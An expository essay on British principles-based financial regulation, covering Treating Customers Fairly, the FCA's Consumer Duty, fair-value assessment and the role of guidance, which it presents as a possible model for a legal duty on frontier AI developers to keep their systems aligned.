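# Principles-based financial regulation as a model for an AI alignment duty

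## Vague legal duties and two ways to give them content

Principles-based regulation sets broad duties about conduct and outcomes and lets firms choose how to comply. The best-known examples come from British finance. In the 2000s the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the United Kingdom's financial regulator until 2013, pressed firms to act on a duty of fairness through a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's work on firms' conduct, has applied a second broad duty, the Consumer Duty, since July 2023.

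Both regulators gave these duties content without a technical standard, meaning a detailed specification from a standards body that someone could use to check a product or process. Their experience is relevant to a possible law requiring frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to ensure that their systems act on the intentions and interests the systems are meant to serve. Such an alignment duty would be at least as vague as a duty of fairness, and somebody would have to work out what it required.

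Firms have to apply broad legal duties to narrow questions. An insurer may need to know whether treating customers "fairly" allows it to charge a customer of ten years more than a new one. An AI developer may need to know whether an "aligned" assistant should carry out an instruction that the user will probably regret. Both words give some guidance, but neither is specific enough to settle the question.

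Legal theorists say a duty has open texture when its text does not settle how it applies to particular cases. Julia Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) illustrates this with speed limits. A driver under a limit of 30 miles per hour has little to interpret, while a driver who must keep to a "reasonable speed" has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the school gates, and a police officer may weigh them differently. The vague rule has an advantage, though, because it prohibits driving at 29 miles per hour through a crowd of children, which the numerical limit allows.

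A rule is certain when the people who apply it share an understanding of it, and precise wording does not guarantee that. In *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, Black, Hopper and Band (2007) point out that the contract law term "consideration" is clear to lawyers but opaque to everyone else. They also compare three ways of telling a broker to carry out customers' orders promptly, and rate each on qualities a rule-maker might want. They use "creative compliance" to mean obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

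| Type of rule | Example | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Execute orders for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Treat customers fairly | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Execute orders within one business day, subject to definitions and listed exceptions | Low | High | High | High |

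The bright-line rule fails when a slower sale would be better for the customer, and a broker can avoid it by bundling small orders into a large one. The ratings reflect only the judgement of three experienced lawyers, and Black herself soon qualified one of them. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) argues that beyond a certain point, making a rule more precise makes it less certain, because every new definition and exception opens gaps and inconsistencies.

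### Two routes from a word to a requirement

One way to give content to a vague legal duty is to have a standards body write a technical specification. A firm that follows the specification then has evidence that it complied with the law. The European Union has a formal version of this arrangement. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard, and once the reference to that standard appears in the EU's official journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the law it covers. The EU's AI Act uses this arrangement.

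When a committee writes a detailed specification, most of the arguing happens once, in advance. A small company can read the specification without a relationship with a regulator, and an outside tester can check the product against it. But the committee has to know what to specify. If it picks the wrong measurements, a developer can pass them all with a system that nobody would call aligned.

The other way is to leave the words broad and let a regulator develop their meaning over time. According to Black and her co-authors, this happens in finance through formal guidance, speeches and letters to chief executives, worked examples, supervisors' discussions with individual firms, published penalties, and the decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on customers' complaints. Much of this is supervision, which means continuing oversight of a firm through data requests, meetings,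 reviews and required changes, short of a penalty. A regulator working this way can respond to a practice that no committee foresaw.

That flexibility creates a risk for firms, which have to apply the duty themselves and may discover afterwards that the regulator reads it differently. Black calls this interpretive risk. She argues that if the regulator punishes every wrong guess, firms will demand detailed rules until they get them, and the principles will survive in name only. The regulator also needs staff with unusual skills, because judging whether a customer got a fair deal is harder than checking a form.

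The two approaches can be combined. The *Companies Act 1989* (1989), the British statute that first provided for principles in investment regulation, allowed a principle to require compliance with a code or standard that someone else had issued. A legislature could do the same for AI by imposing a broad duty and requiring compliance with a technical standard for the parts of it that engineers know how to measure.

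In legal theory, a "standard" is usually a vague requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, as opposed to a 30 mph limit. In engineering and European product law, it is a precise specification. A call to "regulate AI through standards" can therefore mean either of two opposite policies. Even specialists use both senses. In the same article, Black and colleagues use "broad-based standards" for the FSA's principles and "complex standard" for a detailed rule. Using "principle" for a binding rule in general and qualitative terms avoids this ambiguity and leaves "technical standard" for the specification.

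### The Principles for Businesses

The British duties are in a short list called the Principles for Businesses, which the FSA's board made in June 2001 through the *Principles for Businesses Instrument 2001* (2001). The list had eleven entries, including duties to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to keep adequate financial resources. The sixth was a duty to treat customers fairly, and the FCA later added a twelfth for the Consumer Duty.

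The list has an older precursor, which came out of a long dispute between regulators. The Financial Services Act 1986 divided the regulation of investment firms between the Securities and Investments Board (SIB) and several self-regulatory organisations, but left unclear which of them was in charge. As Black recounts, SIB could recognise one of these organisations, or withdraw recognition and cause chaos, but it could not order one to amend its rulebook after recognising it. In May 1989 the government announced that SIB would be able to issue general principles on the conduct of investment business, and that a breach would not expose a firm to civil liability (Hansard, 1989). A breach could still lead to disciplinary action, as the minister John Redwood told the Commons that October (Hansard, 1989).

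SIB used the power to issue ten principles that bound every authorised firm, whichever organisation supervised it. Black dates them to 1992, but her earlier article with Hopper and Band has principles in force from 1990, which fits better with an Act of 1989. She thinks SIB mainly wanted to establish its own position relative to the self-regulatory organisations, and that better regulation was a secondary aim. The fairness duty therefore came partly from a dispute over authority between regulators. This is no reason to reject the duty, but it is evidence against the idea that British regulators worked out the ideal form of a rule and then wrote it down.

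These principles are law, although the name suggests a mission statement. The FSA's *Principles for Businesses* describes them as a general statement of firms' fundamental obligations, with authority from the regulator's statutory power to make rules. The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2006) says that "The Principles are themselves rules." To punish a breach, the FSA had to show that the firm was at fault in some way, but not that it had also broken a detailed rule. In 1999 the FSA told an association of investment banks that it expected few cases based on a principle alone. In June 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, told an enforcement conference that this was no longer the leadership's position, as Black and colleagues record. A year earlier, the FSA had fined Citigroup over a bond-trading strategy that broke two principles but no detailed rule.

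### Four forms of principles-based regulation

Putting a principle in a rulebook settles less than one might expect. Black separates four arrangements that people run together under the one label.

In the first, which she calls formal, the rulebook contains principles, but that doesn't determine how anyone applies them. Her example is the accounting rules that applied to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The American and British rules were almost identical, including their principles. British accounting regulators escaped much of the political fallout partly because they could present their system as principles-based, although the two countries actually differed in how they applied their rules.

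Substantive principles-based regulation is defined by how the regulator behaves. The regulator interprets rules by their purpose, in repeated conversations with firms. It negotiates first and applies more pressure if a firm does not improve. It looks at outcomes, expects firms to work out for themselves how a duty applies, and examines their internal controls. A regulator can do all this without any principles in its rulebook. The British Columbia Securities Commission had to do so because a bill that would have rewritten the province's securities law around principles received Royal Assent in 2004 but never came into force. The commission instead changed how it monitored and enforced the existing rules.

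Black calls regulation "full" principles-based regulation when principles and behaviour are both present. Her example is the FSA, though she says it qualified only "to an extent". Under Treating Customers Fairly, for instance, the FSA applied one broad principle to the whole life of a financial product, from design to complaints. It reviewed firms' internal operations far more closely than an ordinary inspection would, so firms would not have considered it light-touch.

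The last form, polycentric, adds other interpreters. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, every company must retain a "nominated adviser" who guides it on what requirements such as "appropriate" corporate governance mean. Over the years, advisers, companies and exchange officials developed shared understandings that were not in the rules, such as a rule of thumb that a company should offer at least 10% of its share capital to the public. This works well for insiders, but newcomers who had not learned the unwritten understandings disrupted the system, and in 2007 the exchange restated its rules to make some of them explicit.

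Black revised the scheme in 2010, dropping "full" as a separate type and adding "dyadic" for the two-sided relationship between a regulator and a firm. The scheme still centred on the gap between text and practice, which is the part that matters most for AI. A legislature that enacts the words "ensure the system is aligned" has created only the formal type of principles-based regulation. The substantive type requires trained staff, firms that will talk candidly to them, and some trust between the two sides, which Black thinks must exist before the regime can work at all.

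### Why the FSA preferred principles

In April 2007 the FSA published a paper explaining its move towards what it called "more principles-based" regulation. Black finds four reasons in it. The first is effectiveness, since detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public. The second is durability, since a rule about outcomes should outlast changes in the market. Tiner stressed this reason on the day of publication, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). The third is accessibility. Senior managers can absorb eleven principles, whereas smaller firms found thousands of rules "bewildering", a word that Compliance Week quotes from the FSA's paper. The fourth is compliance in substance, because too much detail draws attention to the wording of the rules and away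 from their purpose.

Durability looks the strongest of these arguments for AI, because AI products change faster than committees can meet to update rules. The argument from effectiveness is weaker. Principles had stood above the detailed rules since the early 1990s, so the mis-selling that the FSA complained of happened under both, and the failure of the rules does not show that principles alone would have done better. There were also motives outside the paper. London and New York were competing for financial business, and Black has no doubt that talk of principles was used to gain an advantage.

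Critics of principles-based regulation soon pointed to the financial crisis. *Principles Based Regulation* (2011), a blog post by a company's general counsel, lists sound principles on diligence, risk management and financial resources that the banks had been unable to follow. The criticism is fair, but Black observes that detailed rules did badly in the crisis too. The banks' failures were also mostly failures of solvency and risk control, so they are only weak evidence about whether a broad duty can protect customers from unfair treatment.

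The FSA never governed by principles alone. In 2008, after several rounds of pruning, its Handbook of rules and guidance still ran to several thousand pages. European law dictated some of the detail, and the FSA wanted some of it. Hector Sants, Tiner's successor, said in 2007 that detailed rules would sometimes remain the best way to get a result (Hamilton, 2007, *FSA CEO Says Rules Will Have a Place in Principles-Based Regulation*). After the crisis he went further and called the idea of operating on principles alone "illusory" (Professional Adviser, *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*). The American law professor Lawrence Cunningham had argued in March 2007 that every working system mixes rules and principles, and that regulators should stop labelling systems as one or the other.

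Cunningham is right about whole systems, but a regulator still has to decide how to specify what each duty within a system requires. For Treating Customers Fairly, the FSA made an unusually clear choice. It said in 2006 that it did not envisage any new rules for the programme, and instead offered firms case studies and descriptions of good and poor practice.

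## How Treating Customers Fairly and the Consumer Duty are worded

Principle 6, the sentence behind Treating Customers Fairly (TCF), requires a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". A manager could agree with all of it and still not know what to change. In July 2006 the FSA tried to help by describing what customers would experience if firms complied, in six outcomes:

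1. Consumers can be confident that the firms they deal with have made fair treatment central to their culture.
2. Firms design products and services for identified groups of consumers and aim them at those groups.
3. Consumers receive clear information before, during and after a sale.
4. Where a firm gives advice, the advice suits the customer's circumstances.
5. Products perform as firms led customers to expect, and so does the service, which must also reach an acceptable standard.
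6. After a sale, firms put no unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who want to change product, switch provider, make a claim or complain.

Some of these outcomes are much easier to test than others. A bank can time how long it takes a customer to close an account, and a fund manager can compare a product's returns with the brochure. Confidence in a firm's culture is harder to measure, although the FSA expected boards to receive management information (data on the firm's performance) to help them judge. None of the outcomes mentions price. A firm could sell a well-designed and honestly described product at three times a reasonable price without clearly missing any of them. The FSA thought competition could improve value for money, but did not think consumers or price competition could deliver fairness on their own.

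The FSA added no new rules beneath the outcomes, because it was trying to shrink its rulebook and thought fairness would require different things of different firms. It left senior managers to decide what TCF meant for their own business. It admitted that some firms might prefer the certainty of rules, and suggested that they instead follow a product through its life, from design and marketing to after-sales service and complaints, and ask at each stage whether customers were being treated fairly. It also encouraged trade associations to write industry codes.

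Existing detailed rules stayed in force, and obeying them remained part of treating customers fairly. Beyond those rules, firms had only non-binding material. The FSA described its examples of good practice as "likely to help" a firm treat its customers fairly, which does not guarantee that a firm copying them had complied. *A new Consumer Duty* (2022), the FCA policy statement that introduced the successor regime, describes the six outcomes as guidance on Principle 6, so a firm that missed one broke no rule unless it also broke the principle.

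### Why the FCA chose "good outcomes"

The FCA began to consider a stronger requirement in 2018, when it published a discussion paper on whether firms should owe consumers a duty of care. In the Financial Services Act 2021, Parliament required the FCA to consult on such a duty and to make any resulting rules by 31 July 2022. The FCA made the rules a few days before the deadline.

Principle 12, the first sentence of the new regime, reads: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." During the consultation, some consumer organisations and the FCA's own consumer panel wanted firms to act in customers' "best interests", which they considered a higher standard, while some firms preferred "fair" to "good". The FCA rejected "fair" because it wanted a clear break from Principle 6, and it rejected "best interests" because it thought its more detailed rules would explain "good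 outcomes" well enough. It gave much the same answer to people who found "good" too subjective. But if the detailed rules explain what firms must do, the adjective matters less than either side assumed. The FCA could probably have kept "fairly", attached the same rules to it and ended up with a similar regime, though firms might have taken less notice.

Where Principle 12 applies, it replaces Principle 6 and Principle 7, which deals with clear communication. The old guidance on those principles is still partly relevant. Conduct that would have breached Principle 6 probably breaches Principle 12 as well, but a firm that follows the old guidance cannot assume that it complies with Principle 12.

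### From one sentence to detailed rules

The binding text is in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook. Under Principle 12, three "cross-cutting" rules apply at every stage of a firm's dealings with retail customers. A firm must act in good faith towards them, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

The chapter defines good faith as honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting consistently with what customers can reasonably expect. A firm fails to act in good faith if, for example, it does the same task faster when the firm benefits than when the customer does, without an objective reason. An investment platform could check this by comparing how quickly it accepts deposits with how quickly it pays out withdrawals. The rule on harm covers failures to act as well as actions. Under the rule on financial objectives,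 a firm that sells a product without advice can usually assume that the customer wants to buy it, use it and enjoy its full benefits, rather than having to find out each customer's wider goals.

The Consumer Duty has four outcomes below the cross-cutting rules, each with its own rules. The checks in the last column of the table below come partly from the rules and partly from the guidance printed alongside them.

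| Outcome | Central requirement | Something a firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Approve each product before sale for a defined target market, and test whether it meets that market's needs | Whether people outside the target market are buying it |
| Price and value | Charge a price that is reasonable relative to the benefits | The total price, including fees, that each group of customers pays |
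| Consumer understanding | Communicate so that the intended customers are likely to understand and can make informed decisions | Whether far fewer customers than expected respond to a letter asking them to act |
| Consumer support | Give support that meets customers' needs, without unreasonable barriers | Whether callers wait much longer to cancel than to buy |

Under the Consumer Duty, the firm that designs a new product (the "manufacturer") must not bring it to market if testing shows that it does not meet the needs of its target market. At least once a year, a firm's board must also review a report on its customers' outcomes and confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying with the Duty.

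Under a binding rule, the three cross-cutting rules "exhaust" what Principle 12 requires, so the FCA cannot accuse a firm of failing to deliver good outcomes in a way that none of the three covers. The four outcomes do not exhaust the cross-cutting rules, so a firm could comply with every rule on products, price, communications and support and still breach the Duty by causing foreseeable harm. This lets the FCA act on problems that nobody thought of in 2022, but leaves firms with some of the interpretive risk that Black described.

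The lowest layer is a long non-binding document, the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022). It uses "must" for what a rule requires, "should" for a step a firm ought to consider, and "may" or "could" for one of several ways to comply. The FCA can change its expectations quickly at this level. The guidance refers to a board "champion" for the Duty, but in February 2025 the FCA announced on the web page for its policy statement *PS22/9* (2022) that it no longer expected firms to have one, and left amending the guidance until later.

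### Who the Duty covers, and from when

The Duty took effect on 31 July 2023 for products that were still on sale or open to renewal, and on 31 July 2024 for products that firms no longer sold. The FCA had first proposed a single deadline at the end of April 2023, but allowed more time after objections from almost all the firms and trade bodies that responded. The Duty does not apply to past conduct, which remains subject to the rules in force at the time, but from its start date it applies to products that customers bought years earlier.

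The Consumer Duty protects "retail customers", including people who have not yet bought anything. Who counts as a retail customer varies by sector. For bank deposits, the term covers consumers, very small businesses, charities with a turnover below £1 million, and some trustees. A firm can also owe the Duty to people it never deals with, if it determines or materially influences the outcomes they get. For example, a company that designs an investment fund may owe it to savers who buy the fund through an adviser. According to the FCA, a firm that only provides IT systems does not have that kind of influence.

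Firms, especially those that mostly serve other businesses, have found this boundary hard to locate. In June 2026 the FCA proposed amendments, which the law firm Travers Smith analyses in *A lot of changes, not a lot of change* (2026). With some exceptions, firms would no longer have to apply the Duty to customers who do not usually live in the UK. The FCA would also turn two points of guidance into binding rules. One exempts a firm whose role is too limited or remote to materially influence customers' outcomes. The other makes a firm's obligations proportionate to its ability to determine those outcomes. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first quarter of 2027.

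Travers Smith welcome the residence limit but regard most of the other changes as minor clarifications and think some would make matters worse. For example, the proposals would give lighter duties to a firm that helps design a product without having "substantive control" over it, but the FCA has declined to provide a bright-line test for that control. This supports Black's argument that a new definition can create as much uncertainty as it removes.

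### The limits written into the text

The widest limit on the Duty is the "prudent firm" test. The Duty requires only what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity with the same product and taking proper account of its customers' needs. What is reasonable depends on the product's risk and complexity, the customers' characteristics and the firm's role. A firm selling a risky, complicated investment must therefore take more care than one offering a simple current account.

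Consumer organisations and firms told the FCA that the Consumer Duty's prudent-firm test was less objective than it looked, because each firm would have to guess how a prudent firm would behave. Some consumer organisations also worried that firms would compare themselves with competitors whose standards were already low. The FCA replied that a prudent firm would fully embed the Duty, obey other relevant laws and deliver good outcomes. Under this definition, a firm can't use its competitors' low standards as a defence. But the definition is circular, because the Duty itself requires firms to act as a prudent firm would. The test needs content from somewhere else, such as the outcome rules or a supervisor's judgement.

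The Duty also does not create a new fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act only in another person's interest and must not profit from the position. A firm under the Duty can pursue a profit as long as it follows the rules, so a bank, for example, can sell its own savings account without telling the customer that a rival has a better one.

Principle 12 requires a firm to "act to deliver" good outcomes, but the FCA accepts that some customers will get poor ones. An investor may lose money when the market falls, and a borrower who stops paying may lose a house. The firm does not breach the Duty by failing to prevent such losses if it reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted the risk. If a customer insists on a decision the firm considers harmful, the firm should take steps to make sure the customer understands the risks, but it does not have to prevent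 the decision. When it introduced the Duty, the FCA also chose not to give customers a right to sue over breaches.

The FCA changed the rule on foreseeable harm twice during the consultations, both times over the word "causing". In May 2021 it proposed that firms should "avoid causing foreseeable harm". In December it shortened this to "avoid foreseeable harm". Many firms objected that the shorter version might make them liable for harm outside their responsibility or control. The objection was reasonable, since a mortgage lender can foresee that some borrowers will lose their jobs even though it plays no part in that.

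The FCA put "causing" back in the final rules, but it also made clear that a firm can cause harm by failing to act or through its part in a distribution chain. The firms therefore gained less from the change than it might seem. One of the FCA's examples of foreseeable harm is a customer who falls for a scam because the firm's scam detection was inadequate. Under the Duty, the firm may have caused that loss too, though most people would say the fraudster caused it.

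### A savings account under the fair-value rules

Suppose that a bank has an easy-access savings account that it stopped offering in 2019. The account pays 1% interest and has no fees. The bank's current account for savers is almost identical and pays 3.5%. A customer with £10,000 in the old account earns £100 a year and would earn £350 in the new one. Many of the remaining customers are elderly and have never thought about switching. The bank has to decide whether the old account provides fair value. (The figures are invented. A savings account makes a simpler example than home or car insurance, because general insurers follow separate value rules elsewhere in the Handbook.)

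The bank first has to work out what the customer pays. Under the FCA's definition, a product provides fair value when the amount a customer pays is reasonable relative to the benefits the customer can reasonably expect. The bank can't easily argue that an account without fees costs nothing, because the FCA has said that customers may pay for free current accounts through the interest they forgo, or by letting the bank use their data. The FCA also expects banks to check that the interest rate on each old deposit account provides fair value. Forgone interest therefore counts, but the bank still has to choose which rate to measure it against. The customer loses £250 a year compared with the bank's new account, more compared with the best account on the market, and perhaps nothing compared with other banks' old accounts.

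The bank must then carry out a value assessment that considers the account's benefits, quality and limitations, and its total price, including non-financial costs and charges that arise only in some circumstances. It must also consider whether vulnerable customers are less likely to get fair value. For this account, the benefits might include instant access and service in a branch, and the non-financial costs might include the time it takes to switch. The bank would have to ask whether customers who do not use the internet can find out about the better account.

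The bank may also choose to consider its own costs, market rates for comparable products, and whether it sells a much cheaper product with similar benefits. But the FCA may use the same factors when it reviews the assessment, so a bank that left out its own 3.5% account would have trouble explaining why. If the old account offers paper statements and counter service that the new one does not, the cost of providing them could justify some of the difference in rates.

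The rules settle several arguments in advance. The bank cannot say that its customers must be content because they have stayed, because a binding rule prohibits a firm from relying on customers' views of value in place of its own assessment. A customer cannot insist on 3.5% merely because other savers get it, since the FCA does not expect all old deposit accounts to pay the same rate and the fair-value rules are not a price cap. A bank can also offer new savers a clear introductory bonus, provided that new and existing customers both receive fair value. But it cannot raise prices for existing customers year after year ("price walking") if they end up overpaying significantly.

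If the bank decides that the old account does not provide fair value, it must act to reduce the harm to existing customers and, where appropriate, remedy it. It could raise the rate or help people move to the new account. The rules do not require it to give up vested contractual rights, meaning entitlements it already has under the contract, but that exception would probably not help it here. In the FCA's view, a firm whose customer can leave without an exit charge has only an expectation that the contract will continue, so the bank could hardly claim a right to keep the customer's money at 1% indefinitely. The bank does not have to assess whether the account was fair value before the Duty applied.

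The rules contain no figure for deciding whether £250 a year is too much. Firms can choose which factors to use as long as they can show a reasonable relationship between price and benefits. Two careful banks could reach different conclusions about identical accounts if one compared the rate with that of its newest product and the other with the market average.

A technical standard could remove this disagreement by, for example, limiting the gap between interest rates on old and new accounts to one percentage point. The bank or anyone else could check this in minutes. But the standard would work badly if interest rates fell, because an old account that paid nothing would pass when new accounts paid 0.5%. The fair-value rules would still require the bank to assess what its customers were getting, though a bank that wanted a favourable answer could more easily reach one than under the technical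 standard.

### What became binding

The FCA acknowledged a "significant overlap" between the TCF outcomes and the Consumer Duty, and the main difference is in legal force. TCF's outcome on product design became a binding approval process, with a defined target market and a ban on launching products that fail their tests. The outcome on clear information became a duty to test communications where appropriate. The outcome on barriers after a sale became a rule that covers general enquiries and cancellations as well as switching, claims and complaints. On culture, the Duty requires an annual report to the board and staff incentives that reflect the Duty. Suitable advice did not get its own outcome, but another of the Principles for Businesses already covered it. The Duty's main addition is an outcome on price and value.

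The change makes some breaches much easier to identify. In 2006, a firm that had never compared its prices with its benefits could dispute whether Principle 6 required it to. Under the Duty, a bank with no value assessment has broken a rule, even if its prices are reasonable. It is still hard to show that a price is unfair when the bank has done the assessment and reached a debatable answer. The FCA's detailed rules require a "reasonable" price, products tested "appropriately", and a target market defined at a "sufficiently granular level". These words are as vague as "fairly", but each applies to a much narrower question, on which a firm can usually collect data.

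## Guidance and published examples of good and poor practice

A firm that has collected the data must still decide whether its price is "reasonable" or its testing "appropriate". It can look for help in the regulator's publications, but most of these are not law. They range from formal guidance with numbered paragraphs to remarks in conference speeches.

Published guidance and examples matter a great deal because few firms have a supervisor who knows their business. The FCA (2025) said in a December letter that it had historically reserved close and continuing supervision for the 60 to 70 largest firms. It monitored about 38,000 others for patterns of harm and responded when harm occurred.

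### What each kind of guidance is worth to a firm

Guidance does not bind a firm as a rule does, but the regulator can cite it when penalising a breach of the underlying rule. Kinds of guidance differ in who writes them, whether outsiders can object before publication, and how far a firm can rely on them.

The FCA issues formal guidance under section 139A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and normally consults on it first. Some of it is in the Handbook, beside the rules it explains. FG22/5, the guidance on the Consumer Duty, is outside the Handbook but has the same statutory basis.

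Regulators can publish case studies and examples of good and poor practice within formal guidance or separately. For TCF, the FSA took many of its examples from reviews of what firms were doing. By July 2006 it had published material on subjects including complaints handling, staff pay, marketing and the quality of advice. The FSA warned, mildly, that the poor practice was "likely to get in the way" of treating customers fairly.

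The regulator also sends firms "Dear CEO" letters, which alert chief executives to a problem, and portfolio letters, which explain its concerns about one line of business to all the firms in it. Speeches are even less formal, but officials sometimes use them to announce a change of policy.

Trade bodies write the remaining type of guidance. The FSA introduced a system for confirming this guidance, and described a confirmed document as a "shield" and not a "sword". A firm that followed the document could use it as a defence against enforcement, but the FSA would not hold it against a firm that departed from it. In some areas the FSA left most of the detail to industry. Black recounts that it cut its own rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group, the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group.

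| Material | Author | Consultation | Protection for a firm that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guidance | The regulator, under a statutory power | Normally before publication | Some, but the regulator may expect more if the facts differ |
| Separate case studies and examples | The regulator, often after reviewing firms | Usually none beforehand | None promised |
| Letters to chief executives and portfolio letters | The regulator | None | None promised |
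| Speeches | Senior officials | None | None promised |
| Confirmed industry guidance | Trade bodies, with the regulator's approval | Discussion within the industry | A defence against enforcement, though not a formal safe harbour |

A safe harbour is conduct that the law treats in advance as compliant. A European harmonised standard comes close to one, because following it creates a presumption of compliance. None of the British material gives as much protection.

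### How guidance narrows the Duty

Guidance is most useful when it distinguishes between two similar cases. For example, an investment manager that never deals with the public may not know whether it has the "material influence" over customers' outcomes that would bring it under the Duty. In FG22/5 the FCA describes two such managers. One runs part of a workplace pension scheme's portfolio, under a mandate from a professional client that is entirely independent of the manager. The other runs the assets of a technically independent investment company whose product the manager has helped to design, brand and promote. The Duty probably covers the manager of the investment company but might not cover the pension manager.

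A firm can learn much more from this comparison than from the words "material influence". The FCA looks at how much discretion the manager exercises in practice, so the contract between the two companies is not decisive. A manager can therefore list its decisions about design, price and promotion, and ask which of them affect savers. The comparison does not help much with a manager who only comments on a brochure somebody else wrote.

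Some investors can choose to be treated as "professional clients", and the Duty does not then apply to them. According to FG22/5, a firm that encourages a customer to make this choice "simply to avoid providing consumer protection" would breach the Duty. Whether the encouragement is a breach therefore depends on the firm's motive. The word "simply" leaves mixed motives unresolved, such as when the customer wants access to a riskier fund and the firm wants lower compliance costs. Under the same guidance, a firm that knows another company has misclassified a customer should correct the mistake.

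The guidance also extends the good-faith comparison between tasks that benefit the firm and tasks that benefit the customer. The test is whether the messages that support existing customers are as clear as the ones that sell the product, and whether help after the sale is as good as help before it. The benchmark is the firm's own sales department, so the FCA does not have to say how quickly a call centre should answer the phone, and a small firm with a modest sales operation does not have to match a large bank. But a firm that serves everyone badly would pass this test, and the FCA would then have to rely on the separate rule against unreasonable barriers.

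All three passages leave hard cases open, but they turn a question about good outcomes into questions about discretion, motive and relative effort, which a firm can answer with evidence. FG22/5 also lists the kinds of question the FCA may ask a firm about each of the Duty's four outcomes, and encourages boards to discuss them before the FCA asks.

### How general words acquire fixed meanings

A principle can be vague on paper while the people who apply it settle on a fairly precise interpretation. Black calls this the interpretive paradox, and AIM's unwritten 10% rule is one of her examples. A fixed interpretation saves supervisors from thinking through each case afresh and helps them treat firms consistently. Sometimes it reflects a deliberate policy choice that the regulator has not put in the rules. In either case, firms face something close to a detailed rule, and those outside the group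 that shares the interpretation may not know what it is.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer discusses the same tendency in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), where "standards" means broad legal norms. As Black summarizes his point, regulators "round off" the hard corners of rules and "sharpen" the soft edges of principles. If officials do both, a legislature's choice between rules and principles will matter less in practice than it seems to when the bill is debated.

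The Consumer Duty's board champion, a role that came only from guidance, is a small example of guidance hardening into a requirement. When the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, announced the end of the role in a speech on 27 February 2025, a law firm's bulletin, Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty* (2025), told clients that the FCA was "no longer requiring" a champion, though they could keep one. This may only be loose wording, but if lawyers describe an expectation as a requirement, their clients will probably treat it as one. The underlying responsibility remained, because the FCA continued to expect boards to focus the firm's strategy and culture on good outcomes.

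### Why explanation can make a duty harder to read

The FSA wanted principles that managers could absorb, but it explained one of them through what Black calls a "plethora" of speeches, policy documents and other communications. Compliance staff and their lawyers searched each speech for hints of a new approach and worried that they had missed something. This is part of what she calls the communicative paradox, in which principles meant to make a regulator easier to understand have the opposite effect. A single clarification usually helps the firm that asked for it, but hundreds of them amount to an unofficial rulebook that has no index and often hasn't gone through the consultation that formal rules receive.

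Black thinks that differences in how lawyers and regulators interpret rules are a deeper cause of the problem than volume. Lawyers learn settled methods for interpreting legal texts and expect earlier decisions to guide later ones. Regulators tend to ask what a rule is for and what each reading would lead to. They may decide every case on its merits, and may choose a case partly to send a message to other firms. Black admits that these are simplified types, since many regulators are lawyers themselves.

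The difference helps explain why people often say that managers liked the FSA's approach while lawyers and compliance officers did not. A manager can recognise "treat customers fairly" as an aim, but a lawyer has to say whether a particular exit fee complies, and may be blamed if the regulator later disagrees.

Lawyers often advise on uncertain law, so uncertainty alone cannot explain their dislike of principles. Black suspects the argument is largely about who should have the power to decide. She suggests that lawyers might accept the same principles if courts enforced them, but that regulators or senior managers would then object. She also saw early signs in a 2007 case that the tribunal hearing appeals from the FSA might require the regulator to be considerably precise in what it told firms, even where no detailed rule existed.

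Firms also add to the volume of guidance by asking regulators for specific answers. Regulators reply that firms should work it out for themselves, but each time a regulator gives in, the body of unofficial rules grows. In Black's account, neither side wants to do the other's job, and regulators in particular do not want to become unpaid consultants.

### Do examples prescribe?

Regulators reply that examples illustrate a duty and do not prescribe how to meet it. The FSA said in 2006 that TCF was not a "one-size-fits-all" concept, and FG22/5 similarly says that its examples cannot cover every sector or product and are unlikely to reflect all the facts of a real situation. The regulators are correct about the law, since a firm may ignore an example and comply another way.

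The same caveat also means that following the examples gives a firm less protection. The FCA says it may be reasonable to expect a firm to do more than an example suggests, because the facts may differ. It also tells firms to review all the examples, including those about other sectors, and consider whether they are relevant. A mortgage broker may therefore have to work out what an example about payments implies for mortgages, without any assurance that copying it would be enough. However, the FCA has in effect warned any firm whose practice resembles one of the poor examples.

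Confirmed industry guidance largely avoids becoming a hidden rule, at least on paper, because a firm that follows it gets a defence but a firm that prefers another method is not penalised. However, the industry writes the document that will protect it, so the guidance's value depends on the regulator knowing enough about the subject to recognise a weak draft and being willing to reject it.

### Pruning since 2025

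In July 2024, a year after the Consumer Duty took effect, the FCA asked how it could simplify its requirements and received 172 responses. In its reply the following March, the FCA (2025) acknowledged longstanding concerns about the length and complexity of its rules and guidance. Most respondents preferred changes in particular areas to a wholesale review of the Handbook.

The FCA stopped issuing portfolio letters on 30 April 2025 and announced that, with a few exceptions, it would mark old portfolio and Dear CEO letters as "historical". It then gave the same label to reviews of groups of firms published before 2022, which made up around 80% of such reviews. By December 2025 the FCA had retired more than 90 supervisory publications and more than 100 review reports.

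The FCA is replacing its portfolio letters with nine annual reports on its priorities, each for a different sector. The first, on insurance, came out on 24 February 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA new webpage on regulatory priorities reports* (2026). The FCA will still use Dear CEO letters for significant issues that require action, according to *Supervisory letters*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, but it says that it no longer sets its supervisory priorities through more than 40 of them.

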